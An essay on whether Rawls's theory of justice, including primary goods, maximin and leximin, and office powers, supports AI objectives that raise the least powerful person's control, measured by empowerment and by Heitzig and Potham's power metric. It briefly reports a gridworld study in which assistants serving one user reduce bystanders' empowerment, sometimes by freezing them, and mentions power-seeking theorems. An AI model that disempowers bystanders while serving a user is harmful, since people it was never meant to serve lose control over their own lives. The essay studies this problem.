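# Power as a Rawlsian primary good and the case for guaranteeing everyone a minimum of control

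## The question, and four ways to rank distributions of power

An AI system that assists people also changes how much control each of them has over their own life. When it cannot increase everyone's control at once, its designers have to decide whose to increase first. One possible answer is the person who has the least. Supporters of this answer can appeal to the American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002), who argued that a just society arranges its inequalities to the greatest benefit of its least advantaged members. He also counted certain powers among the goods that such a society distributes. It is far from obvious that this appeal succeeds, because Rawls was writing about constitutions, markets and property law.

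The problem comes up even for an assistant with a single user. A manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few good meeting rooms makes it harder for the rest of the office to arrange its own work, and a nurse's robot can get in a patient's way. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give these examples in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* and measure the effect in simulation. They generated gridworlds (boards of squares with walls and movable boxes) and placed three simulated agents in each: a user, a bystander and an assistant. They trained the assistant to increase the user's *empowerment*, an information-theoretic measure of how strongly an agent's actions can determine later states. Depending on the condition, the bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant in 27 to 96 percent of the gridworlds. The rate varied a great deal with the assistant's objective,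 even on identical layouts, and a more capable assistant did not always do more damage. The simulated bystanders followed fixed policies and could not adapt as people would, so the percentages do not carry over to real offices or hospitals. Still, the result suggests that the designers' choice of objective makes a large difference to people the system was never meant to serve.

### Rawls and Harsanyi

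In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He called this imagined choice the *original position*. Behind a "veil of ignorance", the choosers know general facts about psychology and economics but nothing about their own characteristics or their own idea of a good life (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*). The veil stops them from tailoring principles to their own case. In Rawls's example, a man who knew he was wealthy might propose that welfare taxes are unjust, but would most likely propose the opposite if he knew he was poor. The principles apply to the *basic structure* of society, meaning its main political, economic and social institutions.

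People who do not know what they will want from life need a way to judge how well off they would be that does not depend on their wants. Rawls's solution was *primary goods*, things that citizens need whatever their plan of life, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. *Primary goods, social* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015) quotes a later version of his list, which also includes the powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of responsibility. These *office powers* are the authority that a judge or a manager holds, which is narrower than control over one's life in general.

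Rawls concluded that the choosers would first secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. They would then adopt the *difference principle*, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

The economist John Harsanyi accepted the thought experiment but rejected this conclusion. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, pointed out that he had used the same idea before Rawls first did in 1957, though not under the name "original position". His chooser has an equal chance of turning out to be anyone, and maximises *expected utility*, the average of an option's possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Such a chooser would pick the society with the highest average utility, even if the worst-off would do better in another. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle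 Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, traces this result to a paper Harsanyi published in 1955.

### Measuring power in bits

Applying either view to an AI system requires a quantity for the system to distribute. Here, a person's *power* is their ability to bring about a wide range of the outcomes they might come to want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, call it "the ability to pursue diverse goals". The definition does not require anyone, including the AI system, to know what a person actually wants.

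*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), a revised version of that work, measures power in bits. Someone who can reliably attain any one of k goals has log2(k) bits, the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to k. A care-home resident who can have either of two lunches has 1 bit of power over lunch. If the kitchen will cook any of eight dishes, the resident has 3 bits. A resident who gets the same meal whatever they ask for has 0 bits, however good the meal is.

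Bits add up across independent choices. A resident who can have any of eight dishes at any of four times can reach 32 combinations, or 5 bits (3 for the dish and 2 for the time). If the kitchen makes some dishes only at noon, the resident can reach fewer combinations and has less than 5 bits. Power also depends on reliability. Heitzig and Potham hold that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can only choose between two coin tosses, and their full formula covers goals that a person attains only with some probability.

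In an unweighted count, a choice among eight lunches counts as three bits and a yes-or-no decision about surgery as only one, so the measure depends heavily on which outcomes the designer lists as separate goals. Each extra bit doubles the number of outcomes within reach, so a step from 2 outcomes to 4 counts as much as a step from 128 to 256. The scale therefore gives more weight to an added option when a person has few, even before anyone adds a rule about fairness.

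### Three policies for four people

Suppose that an AI system serves four people and can follow one of three policies. Everyone knows what each policy would do to each person's power, in bits:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 25 | 1 |
| Policy B | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 18 | 3 |
| Policy C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

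Under policy A, the first person can attain either of 2 outcomes, and the other three people can each attain any of 256. Policy B gives the first person 8 outcomes and the others 32 each. Policy C gives everyone 16.

Ranking by **the total** puts Policy A first, with 25 bits against 18 and 16. Since there are four people in every case, it also has the highest average. This ranking does not depend on who holds the bits. Rawls similarly describes the classical utilitarian as indifferent to how a constant sum of benefits is divided, appealing to equality only to break ties. The choice of scale can change the ranking. Two people with 5 bits each have a higher total than two people with 1 and 8 bits, 10 against 9. If one adds up attainable outcomes instead, the unequal pair is far ahead, 258 to 64.

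**The highest total above a floor.** A *floor* is a minimum guaranteed to everyone, after which the system may pursue other aims. A floor of 3 bits rules out policy A and leaves B and C, of which B has the higher total. The counterpart in political philosophy is what Rawls called a mixed conception of justice, which protects liberties and a decent social minimum and then maximises average utility. The choice of policy depends on where the designers set the floor. Policy A wins at 1 bit, B at 2 or 3 bits, and C at 4 bits. Above 4 bits no policy qualifies, so the designers also need to specify what the system should do when it cannot meet the guarantee.

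The **maximin objective** ranks distributions by the position of the worst-off person. The lowest figures under policies A, B and C are 1, 3 and 4, so policy C comes first. It doesn't matter which person is worst off, so a distribution of (8, 1, 8, 8) would rank level with policy A. Moving from B to C gives the first person one more bit and takes one bit from each of the other three, so the number of outcomes each of those three can attain falls from 32 to 16. The size of those losses doesn't affect the ranking, and policy C would still come first if policy B gave each of the other three people 20 bits.

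The maximin objective has the practical advantage of requiring only the order of people's positions, so policy C ranks first whether one counts bits or outcomes. Rawls counted this in favour of the difference principle, because once we can identify the least advantaged, we do not have to calculate how much worse off they are than everyone else. But an error about the lowest person can decide the result by itself. If the designers had underestimated the first person's power under policy B and it were really 4.5 bits, B would overtake C.

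Policies B and C also show the difference between the claim that everyone should have a guaranteed minimum of control and the claim that this minimum should be as high as possible. Policy B satisfies the first claim if 3 bits is enough, but only policy C satisfies the second, so an argument for the first does not by itself establish the second.

**Leximin.** A policy that gives the four people (4, 4, 4, 5) leaves one person better off than policy C does and nobody worse off, but the maximin objective ranks the two policies equal because the lowest figure is 4 in both. *Leximin* breaks the tie by comparing the second worst-off people when the worst-off are level, then the third, and so on. Here the three lowest positions are level at 4 bits and the highest are 4 and 5, so (4, 4, 4, 5) ranks first. Leximin ranks the original three policies in the same order as the maximin objective does, with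 C first, then B, then A.

Rawls called his version of leximin the lexical difference principle and expected that it would rarely be needed. He thought that in a society's basic institutions there will surely be some way for the less advantaged to share in any large gain to the better off. This assumption seems less safe for an AI system that serves a handful of people. If one of four patients on a ward is unconscious and the system can't change that, every policy leaves the minimum at zero bits. The maximin objective then ranks all the policies equally, even if some greatly help the other three patients and others greatly harm them, whereas leximin still distinguishes between these policies.

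Other rankings fall between the total and the maximin objective. Rawls sketched one, which he called less egalitarian than the difference principle and "perhaps more plausible at first sight". In that ranking, every gain counts, but it counts for less the further ahead its recipient already is. Heitzig and Potham's objective belongs to this family.

### One chooser or many people

The word "maximin" also names something quite different. The *maximin rule* is a rule for one chooser under uncertainty: take the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls illustrated it with a small table of payoffs, which Hubin (1980), in *Minimizing Maximin*, reproduces. A single person chooses one of three decisions, and the payoff depends on which of three circumstances turns out to hold:

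| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The worst payoffs are −7, −8 and 5, so a chooser who follows the maximin rule takes decision 3, and needs no probabilities to do so. Decision 3 would also have the best average if the three circumstances were equally likely (about 6.3, against 4.3 for each of the others), so the example does not show how much average payoff a chooser can lose by following the rule. If circumstance 1 instead had one chance in a hundred and the other two were equally likely, decision 2 would average about 10.3 and decision 3 about 7.0, but a chooser following the maximin rule would still take decision 3.

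This table resembles the table of policies. Someone who knew they would be one of the four people, but not which one, could read policy A's figures as a list of their own possible outcomes. By the maximin rule they would choose policy C, which the maximin objective also ranks first. But the reasons differ, because a rule about how much risk a person should accept for themselves does not settle how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. A person who takes decision 2 and ends up with −8 has gambled on their own behalf, and the other payoffs in that row never occur. Under policy A there is no uncertainty, and all four people exist at once, one with 1 bit of power and the other three with 8.

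Rawls was aware of the gap. He objected to utilitarianism partly because it extends a principle that is sensible for one person to a whole society. One person may accept a loss now for a larger benefit later, but in a society different people bear the loss and enjoy the benefit. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) described the rule for uncertain choices and the criterion for fair distributions as "two very different things". In the revised *A Theory of Justice* he used the name "maximin criterion" only for the rule for uncertain choices, partly so that readers would not wrongly conclude that the difference principle rests mainly on an extreme aversion to risk.

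The Rawlsian argument for favouring the least powerful person nevertheless tries to use the original position to get from the maximin rule to the maximin objective. Behind the veil, each chooser treats a question about many people as a question about their own prospects. If every chooser followed the maximin rule, they would all agree to make the lowest position as high as possible, and their agreement is supposed to show that this is a just way to treat the people who actually occupy the different positions. The step looks natural because the rule and the objective both maximise a minimum. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, Rawls later held that the maximin rule alone cannot justify the difference principle. The difficulty arises when the choosers have an alternative that already guarantees a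 minimum they could live with, as policy B does if 3 bits is enough.

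## Which powers Rawls listed as primary goods, and which principle governs each

Choosers in the original position compare societies by the primary goods they could expect in each, so the Rawlsian case for favouring the least powerful person depends on which kind of power the list includes. Rawls reworded the list several times over thirty years. The first edition of *A Theory of Justice* names "powers" as a primary good without qualification. The revised edition drops the word from the main list, and in his later work "powers" refers only to the authority of offices.

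### How the wording changed

Four passages differ between the two editions:

| | Rawls, 1971 | Rawls, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief primary goods (section 11) | rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth | rights, liberties, and opportunities, and income and wealth |
| What the rules of major institutions define (section 15) | liberties and powers | liberties and opportunities |
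| What varies between people besides income and wealth (section 15) | the powers and prerogatives of authority | the rights and prerogatives of authority |
| Inequalities that need a justification, besides income (section 11) | organizational powers | positions of authority and responsibility |

Rawls made these revisions in 1975 for a German translation. In the preface to the 1999 edition, he explains that he wanted to base primary goods on what people need as free and equal citizens, because the first edition had left unclear whether the list simply reflected human psychology. He does not discuss the removal of "powers" there. The removal probably matters less than it seems, since in the 1971 text Rawls already applied his second principle to income and wealth, and to organisations with "chains of command". He did not use "powers" in these passages to mean a person's control over their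 own life in general.

Rawls later gave a fuller list. In *Social unity and primary goods* (1982), he named five headings: the basic liberties; freedom of movement and choice of occupation; the powers of offices, particularly in the main political and economic institutions; income and wealth; and the social bases of self-respect. He kept all five in *Justice as Fairness* (2001). Rawls therefore counted powers as primary goods, but he meant the powers of offices.

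### What an office power is

A judge can exclude evidence and pass sentence, a warehouse manager can set the rota and approve leave, and a licensing official can refuse a permit. These powers belong to the position, so the judge loses them on retirement and a successor acquires them. They are also easy to check, since anyone can look up who may sign a permit. Rawls wanted every primary good to be easy to check. He described primary goods as features of institutions, or of citizens' situation in relation to institutions, and he did not want comparisons between people to depend on how satisfied each of them feels.

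A person can have the powers of an office without having much power in the sense of attainable outcomes, and the reverse is also possible. Someone who inherits a fortune may hold no office and still be able to bring about most of what they come to want. A supervisor on a low wage may direct twelve people and be unable to afford a move to another town. A judge bound by mandatory sentences has great authority over the defendant but little choice about how to use it.

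The reasons Rawls gave in 1982 fit this difference. He thought people need office powers to give scope to their "self-governing and social capacities". He described income and wealth as all-purpose means to a wide range of ends. Power as a designer would measure it, in bits, is therefore closer to his account of money than to his account of office powers.

### One office under three requirements

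In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) stated his principles in the form he kept from then on. The first gives everyone an equal right to a fully adequate scheme of basic liberties. The second requires social and economic inequalities to attach to offices and positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and to satisfy the difference principle.

All three requirements apply to a post such as a city's chief planning officer. Every adult resident has one vote for the council that appoints her and may stand for election to it. These political liberties must be equal. Anyone may apply for the planning job, and fair equality of opportunity requires that equally able and willing candidates have similar prospects whatever family they come from. The candidate who gets the job has an authority over building permits that other residents lack. The difference principle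 permits this inequality only if the system of offices to which her post belongs works to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

Equal votes may give most residents little influence if a few rich ones pay for every campaign. Rawls therefore required the political liberties to have *fair value*, meaning roughly that people's chances of holding office and influencing political decisions should not depend on their wealth or class. He gave no such guarantee for the other basic liberties, so a rich person can publish more books than a poor one without violating the principle of equal liberty.

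Fair value has large consequences for the economy. Rawls objected that a welfare state can guarantee everyone a decent standard of living and still permit inherited fortunes that are incompatible with fair value. He thought that either liberal socialism or a property-owning democracy would be better. In the latter, inheritance law and education spread capital and skills widely from the start, so that a small group cannot control the economy and, indirectly, political life. This is the closest Rawls comes to a general worry about concentrated power, and he bases it on citizens' political equality rather than on the size of the worst-off person's share.

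### The order of priority

Rawls ranked the three requirements, with the basic liberties first and the difference principle last. No gain under a lower requirement can make up for a breach of a higher one.

Suppose a company offers each of a town's 50,000 residents $5,000 a year to give up the vote, and all of them want to accept. In 1971 Rawls considered a similar case, in which people give up certain political rights for a significant economic return and would have had only marginal influence on policy anyway. His ordering of the principles rules the exchange out. In 1981 he added that a society may not deny political liberties to a group on the grounds that its members might block policies needed for growth. A basic liberty may be limited only for the sake of another basic liberty, even when the people who would gain are the same people whose liberties would shrink.

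The priority applies only under what Rawls called reasonably favourable conditions, in which a society's culture, institutions and economy allow people to exercise the liberties effectively. It also permits regulation, as when a council allots each speaker five minutes without restricting what anyone may argue.

A measure of individual power would treat the town's case differently. One vote among 50,000 almost never decides a result, so losing it barely reduces what a resident can bring about alone, while an extra $5,000 a year adds a good deal. A designer who measured each resident's power separately, in bits, and tried to raise the lowest figure could easily recommend the exchange, even though it gives up the kind of power that Rawls protects most firmly.

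The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had complained that *A Theory of Justice* did not explain why people in the original position would give liberty this priority. Rawls replied that citizens have two capacities that matter more than any particular aim: a sense of justice, and the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worth doing in life. They need the basic liberties to develop and use both. He acknowledged that this was a liberal conception of the person and did not follow from rational self-interest alone. A reader who rejects it and cares only about getting more of what people want has much less reason to refuse the $5,000.

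Rawls also changed how much liberty he required. In 1971 he said each person should have the *most extensive* basic liberty compatible with the same liberty for others. From 1981 he required only a *fully adequate* scheme of liberties, still equal for everyone. He kept the maximising language in the difference principle.

### Who counts as least advantaged

Applying the difference principle requires identifying the least advantaged, which is harder when income, wealth, office powers and the social bases of self-respect all vary at once. Rawls said that these goods require an *index*, a single weighted score that combines them, but he mostly avoided building one. In 1971 he assumed that people with more authority generally have more income too, and called this assumption "safe enough". His 1982 essay mostly uses the simplest form of the principle, which counts only income and wealth, and in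 *Justice as Fairness* the least advantaged are the income class with the lowest expectations.

The assumption fails whenever one group has more money and another has more authority. Suppose a shift supervisor and a crane operator each represent a large occupational group. The supervisor earns $28,000 and has 4 points of authority on some agreed scale, while the operator earns $34,000 and has 1 point. If the index values a point at $1,000, the supervisor is worse off, with a total of $32,000 to the operator's $35,000. At $3,000 a point, the operator is worse off, with $37,000 to the supervisor's $40,000. The order reverses at $2,000 a point. A just society would look first at supervisors' pay under the lower weighting, and at operators' lack of authority under the higher one.

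This weakens the advantage of only having to rank people's positions, because with two goods even the ranking depends on how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

In 1971, Rawls proposed taking the standpoint of a representative member of the least advantaged group and asking which combination of goods it would be rational for that person to prefer. He admitted that this relies on intuition. It can also be circular. Suppose the supervisor would trade authority at $1,000 a point and the operator at $3,000. Whichever person's rate we use, that person comes out worst off, which seems to confirm that we chose the right rate. Rawls later answered that the weights should reflect what citizens need for their two moral capacities, not what they happen to prefer, and that legislators can settle the details once they know their society's circumstances. This would remove the circularity, but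 he never said what the weights are.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard raised a related difficulty in 1979. As Rawls reports it, Gibbard set the index aside, considered income alone, and showed that the difference principle then conflicts with the *Pareto principle*, which ranks one arrangement above another if everyone prefers it. Such a conflict can arise if a reform gives every worker one more point of authority and costs each of them $3,000, when each would have paid up to $4,000 for it. They all prefer the reform, but it lowers the lowest income, so an income-only principle rules it out. Adding authority to the index may not remove the conflict. If the index values a point at $2,000, everyone's score still falls by the equivalent of $1,000, and the principle still rules out a reform that everyone wants.

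Rawls did not think this was serious, because he gave the Pareto principle only a subordinate role and thought the reasons for comparing people by primary goods were stronger. That is consistent with his refusal to treat the strength of people's desires as a claim on society. But he has to accept that a public standard will sometimes block a change that nobody objects to.

### Authority at work

Most adults encounter office powers at work, as employees whom someone else may direct. If the difference principle governs these powers, it should apply to how firms distribute authority as well as to what they pay. Arnold (2012), in *The difference principle at work*, argues on this basis that office powers must be shared more widely at work.

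O'Neill (2008), in *Three Rawlsian Routes towards Economic Democracy*, had already reached a similar conclusion from the difference principle. That principle covers every primary good that may be unequal, including the powers of office. An inequality in authority between managers and staff therefore needs the same justification as an inequality in pay. Taxes and benefits can correct incomes afterwards, but they don't change who makes the decisions. O'Neill concludes that justice also requires redistributing authority in advance, through an economy in which many people share in decisions. He leaves the details to legislation and does not, on this argument, treat the entitlement as a constitutional right.

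Rawls explicitly excluded the right to own means of production and laissez-faire freedom of contract from the basic liberties, so neither has priority over the difference principle. Managers and owners therefore cannot defend their authority as a basic liberty. But Rawls denied that his theory contains a natural right to worker-managed firms. O'Neill reports that Rawls rejected the philosopher Rodney Peffer's proposal to give everyone an equal right to take part in decisions within the institutions they belong to. Rawls did not hold authority at work to the strict equality he required for the vote.

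One reply is that employees accept a manager's authority voluntarily. Mayer makes this reply in *Robert Dahl and the Right to Workplace Democracy*, against the political scientist Robert Dahl's claim that employees have a moral right to a democratic voice. Mayer argues that people come under the power of firms and states in different ways, and that accepting a boss voluntarily does not violate anyone's entitlements. Rawls similarly assumes that people generally enter particular positions voluntarily, so that one can judge society from its starting places. The reply works better against Dahl than against Arnold or O'Neill, whose argument concerns how a society shares out a primary good and does not depend on a prior right to a voice. Someone who can choose between ten jobs, none of which carries any authority, still has little choice about being a subordinate.

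The index problem gives a better reply. Suppose the lowest-paid staff in a conventional firm earn $30,000 and have no authority. If they shared control of the rota, they would earn $28,000 and have 2 points of authority. Sharing is better for them if a point is worth more than $1,000. If the conventional firm were productive enough to pay them $36,000, a point would have to be worth more than $4,000. Rawls always meant the difference principle to permit inequalities of authority that help the people with the least. Arnold and O'Neill have a good case that a just society must count authority at work. How widely it must share that authority depends on how much authority counts relative to income, and on how sharing affects productivity and wages.

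In a passage of *Justice as Fairness* that O'Neill quotes, Rawls calls the neglect of workplace democracy "a major difficulty" for his account. John Stuart Mill had expected worker-managed firms to displace capitalist ones because people would prefer to work in them. Rawls notes that this has not happened, and asks whether Mill was wrong about people's preferences or whether such firms have never had a fair chance. He also asks whether the state should subsidise them for a time, and writes that he has "no idea of the answers".

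Scholars also dispute what the principle maximises. Freeman (2024) reads it as raising the position of the less advantaged relative to the more advantaged, not their absolute position, while David Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kevin Kordana contest this reading. The two readings can easily give different results for authority. A law that took a power away from managers and gave it to nobody would improve the relative position of their staff without letting the staff decide anything new. The maximin objective corresponds to the absolute reading.

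A supporter of raising the lowest level of power can therefore cite Rawls for the claim that the authority attached to positions in a society's main institutions belongs, with income and wealth, in a bundle whose lowest level should be as high as possible. Political power is not in that bundle, because citizens are to hold it equally, and no improvement in the bundle can justify taking it from anyone. Rawls was also surer that political power should be equal than he was of the difference principle, which governs the bundle. In his 1999 preface he wrote that the case for the difference principle is less evident than the case for the principles that come before it, and is unlikely ever to have the same force.

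## Whether control over outcomes passes Rawls's test for a primary good

Rawls listed the powers of office as a primary good but left out control over one's life in general. Someone who wants to raise the lowest level of power could argue that Rawls's own reasons support adding it. People must need a primary good whatever their plan of life, and it must be possible to tell who has more of it from facts that everyone can check, without asking how satisfied anyone feels. Income meets both conditions fairly easily, since almost any plan costs money and a tax office can compare two incomes without knowing what either person wants to buy. Whether control meets them depends partly on how we measure it, and AI researchers use two quite different measures.

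### Empowerment as channel capacity

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 to capture "how much control or influence" an agent has, as quoted in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025). They took the mathematics from communication theory. A channel carries a signal from a sender to a receiver, perhaps with errors, and its *capacity* is the most information it can reliably carry, in bits. Klyubin and his co-authors treated an agent's actions as the signal and what its sensors register some steps later as the message received.

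The formula is E = max I(A; S′), where A is the action and S′ is the later state. The *mutual information* between them, I(A; S′), equals H(S′) − H(S′|A), which is the uncertainty about the later state before one knows the action minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The maximum is taken over every way of assigning probabilities to the actions.

A hospital patient with two call buttons, one for a nurse and one for a porter, has 1 bit of empowerment if both always work. If each button brings the wrong person one time in ten, the figure falls to about 0.53 bits, and if the buttons bring people at random, it is zero. More generally, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), an agent whose actions do nothing has zero bits, and one with perfect control over N distinguishable states has log2(N) bits.

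Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, point out that empowerment measures what an agent could do, so the mix of actions in the formula need not resemble the agent's actual behaviour. A patient who never presses either button has as much empowerment as one who presses them all day. That suits a primary good, since money also counts whether or not its owner spends it.

The trouble with the empowerment formula is that it contains no goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case where this matters a great deal. A robot can activate one of two panels for a person who has three moves. The first panel has seven switches that don't affect anything the person might want. At each move the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories,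 or 9 bits. The second panel leads to four outcomes, one of which is the person's goal. The person can reach any one of the four at the first, second or third move, or reach none, which makes 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment activates the first panel, and the person then can't reach any of the four outcomes, including their goal.

No plan of life requires flipping those switches. Empowerment therefore fails the first condition in any environment that offers a lot of influence over things nobody cares about, as most do. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, people care whether a room is clean, but hardly anyone cares where each speck of dust lies.

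### Power as attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham start from goals instead. They define a goal as the set of states of the world in which it holds. A person's capability for a goal, C, is the probability that the person would attain it if they pursued it, discounted for delay.

C is computed one step at a time. It is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the process has ended without it. Otherwise, C is the average value of C at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.95, an outcome that is sure to happen has C = 0.95 if it is one step away and C ≈ 0.86 if it is three steps away. An outcome one step away with an even chance of happening has C ≈ 0.48. The average depends on a model of how this person would pursue the goal, mistakes included, and on what other people and the AI system would do.

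Heitzig and Potham derive the general shape of C from six conditions. One is that C should be zero only if the person has no chance of reaching the goal. The conditions do not determine the exact formula, so Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest one and call this choice pragmatic.

A person's power is then

I = log2 Σ C^ζ,

where the sum runs over all possible goals. Several further conditions lead to this form. Relabelling the goals must make no difference, adding an unreachable goal must make no difference, and power over two unconnected matters must add up. The exponent ζ (zeta) comes from a preference for reliability. If a person becomes slightly worse at attaining an unlikely goal and better by the same amount at attaining a likelier one, their power should rise. This requires ζ to be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham recommend 2.

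The following figures use ζ = 2 and ignore delay:

| What the person faces | Σ C² | Power I (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes, either available for certain | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all | 4 × ¼ = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One fixed outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A random draw among four outcomes | 4 × 1/16 = ¼ | −2 | 0 |

In the second row, the person can attain any of four goals with probability 1/2. Empowerment is a full bit here, because the choice still determines which coin gets tossed. Heitzig and Potham's measure in effect subtracts the uncertainty that remains after the choice, which is also 1 bit. In their full model, they assume that some possible goal already holds in every state, which keeps scores at zero or above. The table leaves out the present state, as they do when they discuss the choice of ζ.

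Their main argument for ζ = 2 is symmetry. Someone with complete control over k outcomes has log2(k) bits, and someone for whom pure chance picks among k outcomes has exactly minus log2(k) bits only if ζ = 2. This symmetry is elegant but has little to do with what people need. A patient who can choose between two uncertain treatments gets the same score as a patient with no choice, and most patients would surely prefer the choice. With ζ = 1.5, the second row would come to 0.5 bits. A designer who sets this exponent therefore decides how much an unreliable option is worth to people.

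### Whether people need it whatever they want

Heitzig and Potham see an advantage in measuring power without knowing anyone's actual goals, because goals change and observers cannot reliably infer them from behaviour. This also matches what Rawls wanted from primary goods, since the measure assigns the same power to a devout person and a gambler who are in the same circumstances and equally skilled at getting what they want.

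There is also a mathematical argument that control is useful for most ends. In 2021 Alexander Turner and co-authors proved that optimal agents tend to seek power, and Yang and colleagues take this line of work to suggest that a majority of reward functions favour keeping future choices open. Suppose a corridor on the left leads to one room, and a corridor on the right leads to a hall with doors to three others. Of the 24 ways to rank the four rooms, 18 put the best room on the right, so someone who knew nothing about their own tastes would do well to turn right. The theorems extend this reasoning to environments with suitable symmetries, where "most" means most of the ways to assign the same set of rewards to the available outcomes.

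This is real support, but the theorems count every assignment equally, and people's wants are not spread evenly across the assignments. If nearly everyone wants the room on the left, the extra rooms on the right help few people. The theorems also assume an agent that always picks the best available option, and people do not always do so.

Turner's theorems fit Rawls's later account of primary goods, which rests on citizens' two moral capacities, less well than his earlier one. One of those capacities includes the ability to revise one's view of what is worth doing. A woman who takes vows at twenty may leave the convent at forty and then need options she had no use for before. If those options disappear in the meantime, the loss shows up in a measure that covers all possible goals, but not in a measure of how well she can pursue her current ones. This capacity for revision seems a better reason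 than Turner's theorems to include control on a Rawlsian list.

### Sen's objection

The economist Amartya Sen argued in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?* that Rawls was measuring the wrong thing, because people differ in what they can do with the same goods. Equal shares may therefore leave them with very unequal abilities. Suppose two people each have $50 a month for transport, and an index of income shows no difference between them. One takes the bus at $2.50 a trip and makes 20 trips. The other uses a wheelchair, has no accessible bus, and makes only two trips by adapted taxi at $25 each.

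Rawls replied that his basic theory assumes citizens whose capacities fall within a normal range, and that legislators can deal with illness and disability once they know how common these are and what treatment costs. This reply keeps the index simple but leaves out some of the people with the least control over their lives.

Sen's criticism is a reason to measure abilities directly, as C does. If the first traveller can reach any of 16 places in a month and the second can reach either of two, the first has 4 bits and the second has 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham cite Sen's work as their inspiration, but they depart from him on one important point. Sen thought that one has to judge which abilities matter. Heitzig and Potham note that a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult to compile, and they treat all goals alike, so seeing a doctor counts for no more than having a preferred colour of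 napkin.

### Power over other people

Some kinds of control are scarce in a way that money need not be. Suppose two flatmates share a thermostat with four settings. If one always decides, that person has 2 bits of power over the temperature. The other gets the temperature they want only by luck, one time in four, and so has −2 bits with ζ = 2, the same as for the random draw in the table. If they toss a coin each evening to see who decides, each gets the temperature they want half the time by deciding and otherwise one time in four by luck. That is a probability of 0.625, which gives each about 0.64 bits. A third arrangement lets one choose between the two warmer and the two cooler settings and the other choose within that pair. Each can then attain any particular temperature with probability 1/2, so both have 0 bits.

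The flatmate who used to decide therefore loses a lot of power by sharing, falling from 2 bits to 0.64 or to 0, while the other rises from −2 bits to the same level. Part of the first flatmate's loss comes from the preference for reliability, since neither can be sure of a temperature that the other also influences. Without that preference (at ζ = 1), the first flatmate would still fall to about 1.3 bits or to 1. If they instead decide on alternate evenings, and the goal is to have the chosen temperature on some evening soon, both have nearly 2 bits. How much one person's power reduces another's thus depends on which goals one counts and how long people can wait.

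Yang and colleagues saw a similar conflict in their gridworlds. When the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, it harmed the bystander in 96 percent of layouts if it tried to infer the user's goal and help with it, and in 27 percent if it maximised the user's empowerment. These were the highest and lowest rates of harm they found. In another experiment, they trained the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the assistant had harmed the bystander when it served only the user, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals as a result.

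None of this rules out control as a primary good. Rawls listed the powers of office, which are relative too, since a manager's authority is authority over someone. But this relativity limits what people in the original position could ask for. They can all prefer a society with higher incomes, but they cannot all have the final say over the same thermostat, so they have to settle how to divide control over shared matters. The theory is less developed on this question. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the standard definition of empowerment does not extend directly to several interacting agents, and Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate people's ability to influence one another's power.

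### When more options hurt

Rawls thought it rational to want more primary goods rather than fewer, partly because nobody has to accept a larger share. That is plausible for money, which people can give away, but an unwanted option can be harder to get rid of. For example, a voter who could prove how they voted would be open to bribes and threats, and the secret ballot protects voters by removing that ability.

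Options can also do harm simply by being numerous. Heitzig and Potham model a person who chooses from a menu of k items and sometimes picks the wrong one. The probability of picking the intended item is

p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

where β measures how accurately the person chooses. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows mistakes become rare. Since each of the k goals has capability p, the person's power is log2(k·p^ζ). A longer menu raises k and lowers p, and power is greatest at about

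k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

For β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has 19 items and gives the person 2.4 bits. A menu of five gives 1.8 bits, and a menu of a hundred gives only 1.5, because with a hundred items the person finds the right one 17 percent of the time. A robot that maximises empowerment would instead offer as many items as possible.

This partly answers the objection, because the measure accounts for options becoming a burden. But the recommended menu is still surprisingly long. With ζ = 2, it has 19 items, and the formula implies that a person picks the intended one only 53 percent of the time. In a care home, residents would get the wrong lunch almost every other day, which would not normally be considered ideal. A larger ζ shortens the menu. With ζ = 5, the best menu has about five items, and the person chooses correctly 83 percent of the time.

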